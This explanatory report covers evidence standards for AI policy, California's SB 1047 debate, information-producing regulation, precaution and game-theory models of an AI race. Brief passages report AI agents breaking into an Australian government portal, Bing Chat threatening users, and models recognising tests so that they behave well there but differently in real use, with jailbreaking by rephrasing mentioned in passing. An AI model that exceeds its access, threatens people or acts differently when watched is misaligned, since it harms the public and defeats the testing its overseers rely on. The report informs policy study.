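# Evidence for AI policy and international cooperation on AI safety

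## What governments have to decide, and the terms used

AI policy is the work governments do to gain the benefits of artificial intelligence and limit its harms, through laws, funding, testing, purchasing, and a good deal of informal pressure on companies. International cooperation on AI safety is the part of this work that governments do together. Most of the debate is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, was one in 2025, but more capable models have since been released.

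Governments have to ask why one country's safety from AI would depend on what other countries do, and how much a government needs to know before it acts.

### Why one country's choices reach another

A company can train an AI model in one country and sell it in a hundred others, and the people it harms may live in any of them. A *cross-border externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the country whose decision caused it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks online with little human supervision) broke into an Australian government portal. Australian voters had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, supervised its agents.

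The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds some related problems. Firms can move to wherever the rules are loosest, and incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective. Applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world also rely on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once.

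*Race dynamics* means competition in which each party cuts safety effort because it fears that rivals will get ahead. For example, a firm might drop its last two weeks of testing because a competitor has announced a launch date. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between countries, in which a government that treats AI as a strategic asset may hesitate to slow its own developers if it believes that other governments are not slowing theirs. Even a careful country creates the same pressure if its rival cannot see that it is being careful.

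International coordination limits what a government may decide for itself, leaves fewer countries trying out different rules, and can take years of bargaining between states that want different things. Bengio and colleagues count all of these as drawbacks and leave open where coordination is worthwhile. Some protections work within a country whatever other countries do. For example, a country can make its DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, or get its hospitals to keep offline backups. Advocates of cooperation therefore have to argue for it risk by risk, and their argument is strongest where the danger comes from a model that the threatened country did not build and cannot switch off.

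### What a government should know before it acts

*Evidence-based policy* is policy that a government chooses and revises using systematic evidence about a problem and the effects of possible measures. Few people oppose it. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) place him in a loose coalition of politicians, academics and investors who want to delay highly committal measures until the evidence is compelling.

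People disagree about the *standard of evidence*, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a given measure. This standard can reasonably differ between measures. A legislature might require companies to report accidents because of a plausible worry, but still want trial results before it bans a product. The reporting requirement would be an *evidence-seeking policy*, Casper and colleagues' term for a rule whose main purpose is to produce information, such as a duty to register, test, disclose or report. One example is the European Union's upcoming requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents.

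The *evidence dilemma* underlies the disagreement: acting early risks a wrong or needless measure, and waiting for clear evidence risks acting too late. An early measure can miss later developments. Some regulators, for example, decide which models to cover by how much computation went into training them, but developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, worries more about acting too late. When he launched a UN scientific report on AI in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

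### Who holds the evidence

Very few organisations can build a frontier model, and nearly all of them are in two countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, gives these figures for 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of linked machines that train and run models), China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Private firms produced 91% of that year's notable models. American institutions made 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13.

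These numbers probably understate how concentrated advanced AI development is, because the definition of "notable" is broad. Under the definition that Bengio and colleagues take from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model can qualify with a thousand citations or a training cost above $1 million, while a leading system costs hundreds of millions. The cluster figures also cover only known machines, so they omit any data centre that a company or an army keeps secret. A few other places hold parts of the supply chain. ASML in Europe has at least 80% of the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC in East Asia has a similar share of leading-edge chip production. That gives their governments some leverage, but no information about what a finished model can do.

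Governments need tests for this. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as having a model try to break into a staged computer network. Some evaluations measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. For example, a researcher might give one group of novices a chatbot and another group a search engine, set both the same laboratory task, and compare the results.

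AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The law requires them to disclose some information, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts otherwise see mostly the test data that developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the standardised independent assessment that medicines and aircraft go through. Developers have some respectable reasons for withholding information, such as trade secrets and security, and some less respectable ones. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong, so whatever its engineers learned stayed within the company.

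Governments have set up *AI safety or security institutes*, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI models and study their risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had reached agreements with five developers by May 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues could find no testing purpose in it for those 30 days other than determining whether the order covers the model.

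A government with access to a model may still get test results that make the model look better behaved than it is, even if the company has hidden nothing. This can happen because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that notices artificial details in a test scenario might behave well there but differently with real customers. Bengio and colleagues found that models have distinguished tests from real use more often since January 2025.

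Most countries are not yet close to facing this problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN count of 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the field. For these governments, cooperation is mainly a way to learn what is happening in AI.

### Evidence of what?

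People who say there is "no evidence" for an AI risk can mean quite different things. A government needs evidence on four separate points: whether a hazard exists, how likely and how large the harm is, whether a measure reduces it, and whether others comply. The hazard might be, for example, that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

Governments have to decide whether the hazard exists, where a hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The tests left the hazard possible but did not demonstrate it.

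If a model does have a dangerous capability, policymakers still have to ask how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Someone with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to tell how much those barriers still hold people back. Policymakers also have to ask about *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. If a library and a search engine would have been just as useful, restricting the chatbot does little to reduce the risk.

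Whether a measure works is a separate question. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Safeguards on finished models have become harder to get around, though users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. These findings cover how models behave when researchers test them, and there is very little evidence on how such measures affect the amount of harm in the world.

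Governments also have to judge whether companies and other states will comply. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. There is little incident reporting or monitoring, so outsiders can hardly tell how consistently the companies follow them. The problem is harder between states, because a single developer abroad can publish the weights of a comparable model (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Governments that fear this want *verification*, which means ways for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it. For example, an inspector might count the chips in a foreign data centre.

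A government may know that the hazard is real, that the harm would be enormous and that a certain limit on developers would help, and still refuse to impose the limit alone because it expects its rivals to ignore it. It does not have to consider foreign compliance when a measure is purely domestic, such as the screening of DNA orders.

### Forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" is also a loose term. It covers sharing information, common standards, mutual restraint and joint institutions, which require very different amounts of trust.

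Sharing information is the least demanding form of cooperation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the US and China would start regular talks on AI, with a meeting due by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Such warnings can help both countries even if they trust each other on nothing else.

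Under common standards, countries agree to measure or report the same things in the same way. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, has such a reporting framework under its Hiroshima AI Process. Cheating is less of a concern than in arms control because most countries benefit from matching the others, but it becomes a bigger concern when a standard requires expensive testing.

Mutual restraint means that each side gives something up on condition that the other does. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is one side's account of a conversation, and the promise would be very hard to check from outside. A country that keeps such a promise while its rival secretly breaks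 it may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything.

Joint institutions are standing bodies that several countries run together, and they can serve any of the other purposes. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Other joint bodies exist only to inform governments. They produce *international scientific assessments*, in which experts from many countries report what is known, disputed and unknown. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel consists of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

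China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagree about how much international cooperation on AI they want. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Veja reported, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of it. An alert channel can work despite that disagreement, but a joint regulator probably could not.

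### From Bletchley to Geneva

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leaders mandated the *International AI Safety Report*. Seoul hosted the second summit in May 2024. The next two summits dropped "safety" from their names: Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit" in early 2026. The UN set up a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first.

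AI capabilities improved a great deal between those meetings. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months, or grew roughly threefold to eightfold a year. Bengio and colleagues put the change during 2025 near the lower end of that range. They found that agents could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, and leading systems still failed at some tasks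 that look simple, but the figures are good enough to show how fast a policy document becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025. At the faster of the two rates, task length could have doubled nearly twice more by the time delegates met in Geneva seven months later.

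## How much evidence to require before acting

In 2024, California's legislature had to decide how much evidence was enough when it passed SB 1047, and much of the later argument about evidence and AI policy began with the debate over that bill. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and take reasonable steps against any such capability that they found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to be able to switch off models they controlled and to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm.

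### The dispute over SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that no standard test could confirm whether a model was able to cause a "critical harm", and that the bill tied developers' liability to guidance that did not exist.

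Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that developers acknowledged these dangers and had already promised to run such tests. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards. Four professors took his side in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought the risks probable enough to make safety testing necessary.

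Lofgren and Wiener were partly arguing about different kinds of evidence. Lofgren wanted evidence that models had caused mass harm, while Wiener had evidence that experts and developers thought models might soon be able to cause it.

Governor Newsom's veto message is less one-sided than the line people usually quote from it. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He partly objected to the bill because it covered too little, since small specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as expensive ones. He also asked for "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which sounds like a request for forecasts grounded in data, a much lower standard than proof of harm.

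Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" around the bill, many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe at all. The phrase is older than the bill, and two administrations with very different views of regulation have both claimed to follow the evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, recall that President Biden issued a memorandum in 2021 committing federal agencies to evidence-based decisions. President Trump withdrew it four years later and issued an order on "gold standard science" instead.

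### Policy as a source of evidence

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made an academic version of the slogan's argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They did not say how high that standard should be or which policies count as highly committal.

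Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 19 co-authors published a fuller version in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the article, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid being paralysed by a lack of good evidence. He also noted that fields differ in the evidence they accept. Health officials look for randomised trials and economic officials routinely act on forecasts, but AI has no settled custom of either kind.

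The co-authors separated harms that AI already causes, such as scams, fake intimate images and privacy violations, from risks with only partial evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems. Experts disagree sharply about the second group, and the co-authors took this as a reason for governments to gather more evidence.

They first propose that governments give developers incentives to test their models before release and to let outsiders test them too. Developers and testers should then publish the conditions of the tests, including who paid, how long the testers had, how much access they got and whether they were free to report bad results. Readers need these details because a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety if the tester had only two days and a restricted version of the model.

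Companies should also have to disclose more about their safety practices to the public as well as to governments, because journalists, academics and ordinary users often discover harms. When researchers scored 14 major AI companies for transparency in 2024, most scored poorly on disclosing how they reduce risk. Once a model is in use, the co-authors want governments to monitor the harm it does, partly through incident reports. Nobody has yet settled who must report, what counts as an incident or who should receive the reports.

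Independent researchers need legal protection for some of this work. To find out how easily a criminal could misuse a chatbot, a researcher often has to *jailbreak* it, or get around its safeguards. That usually breaks the terms of service, so the researcher risks losing the account or being sued. A *safe harbor* would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly disclose what they find. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one.

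The last proposal is to build scientific consensus through bodies like the one that produced the *International AI Safety Report*. The co-authors also recommend protections already supported by good evidence. Better computer security, for example, would help against hackers whether or not AI turns out to make them more capable.

These measures are sensible, and most would be useful whoever is right about the risk of catastrophe. But a government that adopts all of them still has to decide what to do about a possible disaster while it waits for the results.

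### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues replied in early 2025, so they were answering the 2024 text rather than the *Science* article. They argue that the available evidence is biased, that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, and that governments can pass rules that produce evidence at little cost. They conclude that producing evidence should be the first aim of AI regulation.

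The biases have several sources. Companies choose what to disclose, as Microsoft did after its problems with Bing Chat. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but the same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. Even standard tests can mislead. One review found that many safety tests mostly tracked a model's general capability.

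Unprecedented harms leave no record to study until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think these successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The nine flights were evidence that the shuttle worked, but they were poor evidence about a fault that appeared only under certain conditions.

It also matters who does the research. Most researchers come from a handful of countries and may overlook problems elsewhere. In India, for example, caste, religion and 22 official languages affect who gets treated unfairly. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, of which just 2% mentioned any negative potential. It also cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or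 received funding from them.

This is a good reason to distrust a thin record of harm, but a weaker reason to think that the record errs in only one direction. People who fear an AI disaster are more likely to make a career of studying AI risk, and successful laboratory demonstrations of frightening capabilities get attention that failed ones do not. Casper and colleagues do not weigh these pressures against the ones they list.

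### Rules that produce information

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to go ahead with a labelling rule, because the rule is how people come to understand more.

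They propose 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and require developers to register frontier models. Developers would document each model's intended uses, the risks that they and independent assessors found, their plans to reduce those risks, their security, their computing power and their shutdown procedures. They would also monitor models in use and report incidents. The authorities would see these documents in full, and the public would see them with sensitive parts removed. The remaining goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.

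Much of the scheme depends on the power given to courts. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may later read the memo to a jury. Ford lost such a case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, in California. An engineer who reports a hazard by email can therefore make the company worse off, so the company has a reason to prefer that nobody does. A duty to document risks would remove the advantage of silence, and a comparison in court would expose a firm that had documented much less than its rivals.

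Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against the 15 goals in early 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Goals fully met | Goals partly met |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 7 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 |
| United States | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

Even this table overstates what governments have done. Brazil's scores all come from a bill that had not become law, and the partial scores of Canada and the United States are all for proposals. Britain scores only for having an institute. No jurisdiction gave its courts the power to compare documents. The scores count rules on paper, so a country gets credit for a reporting duty even if the reports turn out to be useless.

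Developers may object that this paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that people in a democracy should not want to be protected from information about what they consume.

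That answer seems right, but Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downsides of a registration rule "practically negligible". A government file on frontier models, their security and the location of their computers would be an attractive target for spies. Qualified outside assessors are scarce. And a process rule is no longer light once it carries heavy liability. SB 1047 blurred the line between process rules and heavier ones. Its duties to test and document were process rules, but its duty to reduce the dangers, which was backed by liability, went further. Someone could accept Casper and colleagues' whole argument and still oppose that part of the bill. Lofgren herself supported the bill's whistleblower protections.

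By the summer of 2025 the two camps had moved close together. Both wanted outside testing, public disclosure, monitoring after release and safe harbors for researchers. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that people had used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance", and Casper and colleagues had made much the same complaint. Even the 2024 text had suggested a registry of capable models and reports of misuse, though it did not specify what regulators should do about either. The camps still disagree about testing before release, which Bommasani and his co-authors would encourage with incentives and Casper and colleagues would let governments require.

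California also moved toward this common position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, recommends "trust but verify" and counts historical analysis, modelling and simulations as evidence alongside empirical research. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law drops much of what SB 1047 would have required but keeps most of the provisions that would generate information.

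### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with those of tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they write that companies in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and told the public that the evidence was too thin to act on. Governments acted early on the ozone layer, through the Montreal Protocol, but regulated tobacco decades late. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

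There are real similarities. AI companies fund much of the research on their own products and know things about them that outsiders do not. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 call had undisclosed industry affiliations, including a vice-president at Meta. The *Science* article does list such ties. Those five signatories should have disclosed theirs. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

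Hiscott points out that some leaders of AI companies talk publicly about the dangers of what they are building, which tobacco executives did not do. Her cynical explanation is that a company that warns of danger can present itself as the only one competent to handle it. This may be true of some companies. But if silence about a risk and loud warnings about it both count as signs of manipulation, the comparison with tobacco no longer predicts anything.

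Tran and colleagues studied one place where manipulation could show up, the written comments that anyone can send an American agency when it considers a rule. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal rules and requests for information about AI, then extracted the sources that each comment cited. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Businesses running a tobacco-style campaign might have done the reverse and buried regulators in technical studies. Earlier work that Tran and colleagues cite found that opponents of federal tobacco rules had relied on sources with conflicts of interest and sources without peer review. In the AI comments, every type of commenter cited both preprints and peer-reviewed articles.

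Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments *alone*. But a company can also lobby officials in private or pay for research long before anyone cites it. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight in reports by committees in American states. The public comments are therefore evidence against only one form of the tobacco story.

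A deeper problem is that the famous precedents are all cases in which the warnings proved right. A fair test would also include warnings that did not hold up. In 1977, after studies in rats, the United States required a cancer warning on foods containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener, and it dropped the requirement in 2000 when researchers concluded that the finding did not carry over to humans. In the case of tobacco, researchers had by 1965 followed large numbers of smokers and found that they died of lung cancer at much higher rates than other people, but nobody had comparable data on AI and biological weapons in 2024. The tobacco case is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is not evidence of whether another danger is real.

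### Precaution and its critics

The best-known rule for acting without proof is the *precautionary principle*. Its most cited version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is modest, since it removes only one excuse for delay and still requires measures to be cost-effective.

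The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. *Regulating AI* similarly suggests that governments could ask what evidence of benefits justifies the spread of AI, instead of asking only how to reduce its risks. Under that rule, a developer could not answer a critic by pointing out that nobody has proved harm.

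The standard objection, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that precautions carry risks too. A rule that delays a dangerous drug can also delay a life-saving one, so if a government applied a strong precautionary principle consistently, it would have to forbid the precaution as well as the thing it guards against. In practice, people consider a policy cautious because they notice some risks and ignore others. Lofgren's letter gives an example of the risks a precaution can carry. She expected SB 1047 to make large companies stop releasing open models, on which many smaller firms depend.

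Sunstein's objection is strong against the Wingspread version but much weaker against the Rio version, which already takes cost into account. His critics and supporters still have to compare risks, and some researchers doubt that this is possible for AI. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. They may be right that the estimates are poor, but a government that declines to make one still has to choose whether to act, and if it does nothing, it behaves as though the chance were small.

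Timing makes the choice harder. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, argues that people can easily change a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called *Collingridge's dilemma*, and the evidence dilemma is nearly a special case of it.

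Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong, which does not mean regulating everything early. This advice is useful for AI because some choices are harder to reverse than others. A government can repeal a registration rule in a few months, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of private computers.

### An illustration of acting now or waiting

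A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a precaution costs K and fully prevents a harm of size H. The danger is real with probability p. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real. If the danger is real, there is a probability q that the government will learn this too late to prevent the harm.

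Acting now costs K whatever the truth is. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government suffers H with probability q, and otherwise it takes the precaution late and pays K. The average cost of waiting is therefore p × (qH + (1 − q)K). Acting now is better when K is smaller than that, which works out as:

H/K > (1 − p(1 − q)) / (pq)

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and a precaution against it costs $1 billion. If there is a 50% chance that the warning comes too late, the precaution is worth taking now only if the harm would exceed $39 billion. If the chance of a late warning is only 10%, the harm would have to exceed $191 billion.

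Two people can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and still disagree about whether to act, if one expects clear warning signs and the other does not. Public debate is mostly about p, but q deserves at least as much attention.

The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If nobody is collecting evidence, a government may learn that a danger is real only when the harm arrives. In that case q is 100% and the threshold falls to 20. The calculation also assumes that the precaution works perfectly. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles from 39 to 78. This matters for international policy because a limit that only one country imposes may prevent only a fraction of the harm. Side effects like those that worried Sunstein should be counted in K.

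Average losses may also be the wrong guide. The formula treats a 5% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $5 billion, but many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster their country could not recover from.

Cheap precautions are easy to justify. If a registry of frontier models cost $10 million and would prevent the harm, a harm of $390 million would justify it where the threshold is 39. Reversible precautions are also easier to justify. Suppose the government could recover 80% of the cost if it learned that the danger was not real, for example by repealing a rule before companies had spent much on it. The threshold would then drop from 39 to about 9, or from 191 to 39.

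A measure that produces information can be worth having even if it prevents no harm by itself. Suppose a precaution costs K, the harm would cost 100K, and there is a 50% chance that a warning would come too late. Waiting then costs about 2.5K on average, so the government should act now at a cost of K. If a reporting rule cut the chance of a late warning to 10%, waiting would cost only about 0.55K. Waiting would then be better than acting now as long as the rule cost less than about 0.45K. Good monitoring can therefore weaken the case for immediate limits, which gives opponents of those limits a reason to support it.

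### Commitments with a trigger

In an *if-then commitment*, a government or company agrees now to take a specific measure later if a particular finding comes in. This is meant to keep the benefits of waiting without its main danger. Transformer quotes an example from Holden Karnofsky. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on producing chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

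People who disagree about the future can agree on an if-then commitment. Someone who thinks that models will never reach the level that triggers a restriction loses little by signing, because the restriction would never take effect. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends *adaptive governance*, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of and revise their controls as they learn more. This is good advice, but it is vague about when to revise, which an if-then commitment specifies in advance.

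Agreeing on the measure beforehand also saves time, and in the calculation it lowers q. Transformer describes a scenario in which legislators wait until a model crosses a dangerous line and then need another 24 months to pass a law. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, as it did in the study that the UN's scientific panel cited, it would double between three and six times in those 24 months.

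Some advocates would leave it to companies to make these commitments binding, while others want governments to write the triggers and responses into law. Transformer prefers the approach in SB 1047, which would have required companies to write and follow safety plans but let them decide the contents. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will drop voluntary promises, and that legislators do not yet know enough to specify the triggers themselves.

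That ignorance is the main weakness of the approach, because someone has to define the trigger and measure whether a model has reached it. "Able to help a novice make a biological weapon" describes the worry clearly enough, but a legal test would also have to specify how skilled the novice is, how much help counts and how often the attempt must succeed. A model might also behave differently because it detects that it is being evaluated.

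The dispute about standards of evidence arises again in defining the trigger. One version takes effect when tests show that a model has the dangerous capability, and another when tests fail to rule it out. If the results are ambiguous, the first allows an ordinary release and the second requires extra protection. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out the danger were voluntarily following the second version. A law would have to specify which version applies and who runs the tests. Lofgren's complaint that no standard test existed would apply to either version. If developers do their own testing, a company that wants to release its model also decides whether the trigger has been met.

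## Models of competition between developers and between states

Whether a country should act alone to limit AI depends partly on how its rivals would respond. Researchers study this problem with *game theory*, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can show what a government would have to believe for racing or holding back to make sense, and therefore which facts are worth knowing, but they cannot show how dangerous AI is.

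### The argument for coordination and where people attack it

The argument has three premises: AI failures can harm people in other countries, careful testing takes time and staff that a developer could otherwise spend on its next model, and developers and governments want to be first, for profit or military power. The conclusion is that each of them will put less effort into safety than they would all prefer, unless it knows that the others face the same limits.

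Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies prepare too little for failures because each pays the full cost of its preparation, while most of the benefit goes to others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would make it harder for the United States and China to do safety research together.

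Critics dispute different steps. Some would rely on protections at home, which weakens the first step. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the United States would make its AI systems more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons without trying to win the race or slow it. Such preparations would do little against an AI system that nobody can control.

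The second step is not always true either, since some safety work pays for itself by making a product more attractive to customers, such as work that keeps an agent from deleting their files. But the argument only requires that the last and most expensive part of the testing slow a developer down.

People disagree most about the value of being first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) will completely dominate all others. Other researchers doubt that the winner would gain such a decisive advantage. If a rival can catch up in six months, a country has much less reason to skip safety tests to finish first.

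The conclusion fails if the danger is so great that every government would hold back for its own sake, without an agreement. It also fails if nobody can bind the others, in which case the first three steps support racing. A speaker quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* takes the second view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

### A game between two states

An invented example shows how much the results of these models depend on the numbers chosen. Two states each choose whether to test a new AI system properly or rush it out. A state that rushes alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both rush, neither gets ahead. Each state that rushes also adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each state would lose D.

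If D is 100, each state that rushes lowers both states' payoffs by an average of 5. The payoffs are as follows, with the first state's listed first.

| | Second state tests | Second state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| First state tests | 0 / 0 | −15 / 5 |
| First state rushes | 5 / −15 | −10 / −10 |

If the second state tests, the first does better by rushing, since 5 is more than 0. If the second state rushes, the first still does better by rushing, since −10 is better than −15. Both states reason this way and end up at −10 each. If both had tested, each would have got 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both chose differently.

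Rushing always improves a state's position by 10 and worsens it by 5% of D, so it is the better choice whenever D is below 200. In that range, good intentions are not enough to prevent rushing, but a fairly small penalty would be. At D = 100, any penalty above 5 makes testing the better choice for both states, provided that someone can detect rushing and enforce the penalty.

If D is 400, a state that rushes alone gains 10 and loses 20 on average, so both states test even without an agreement. But this assumes that they know the risk. A government that believes rushing adds only 1 percentage point to the risk expects to gain 10 and lose 4, so it rushes. If both governments make this mistake, each expects to lose 8 but loses 40 on average. Evidence that both trusted could change their choice without a treaty.

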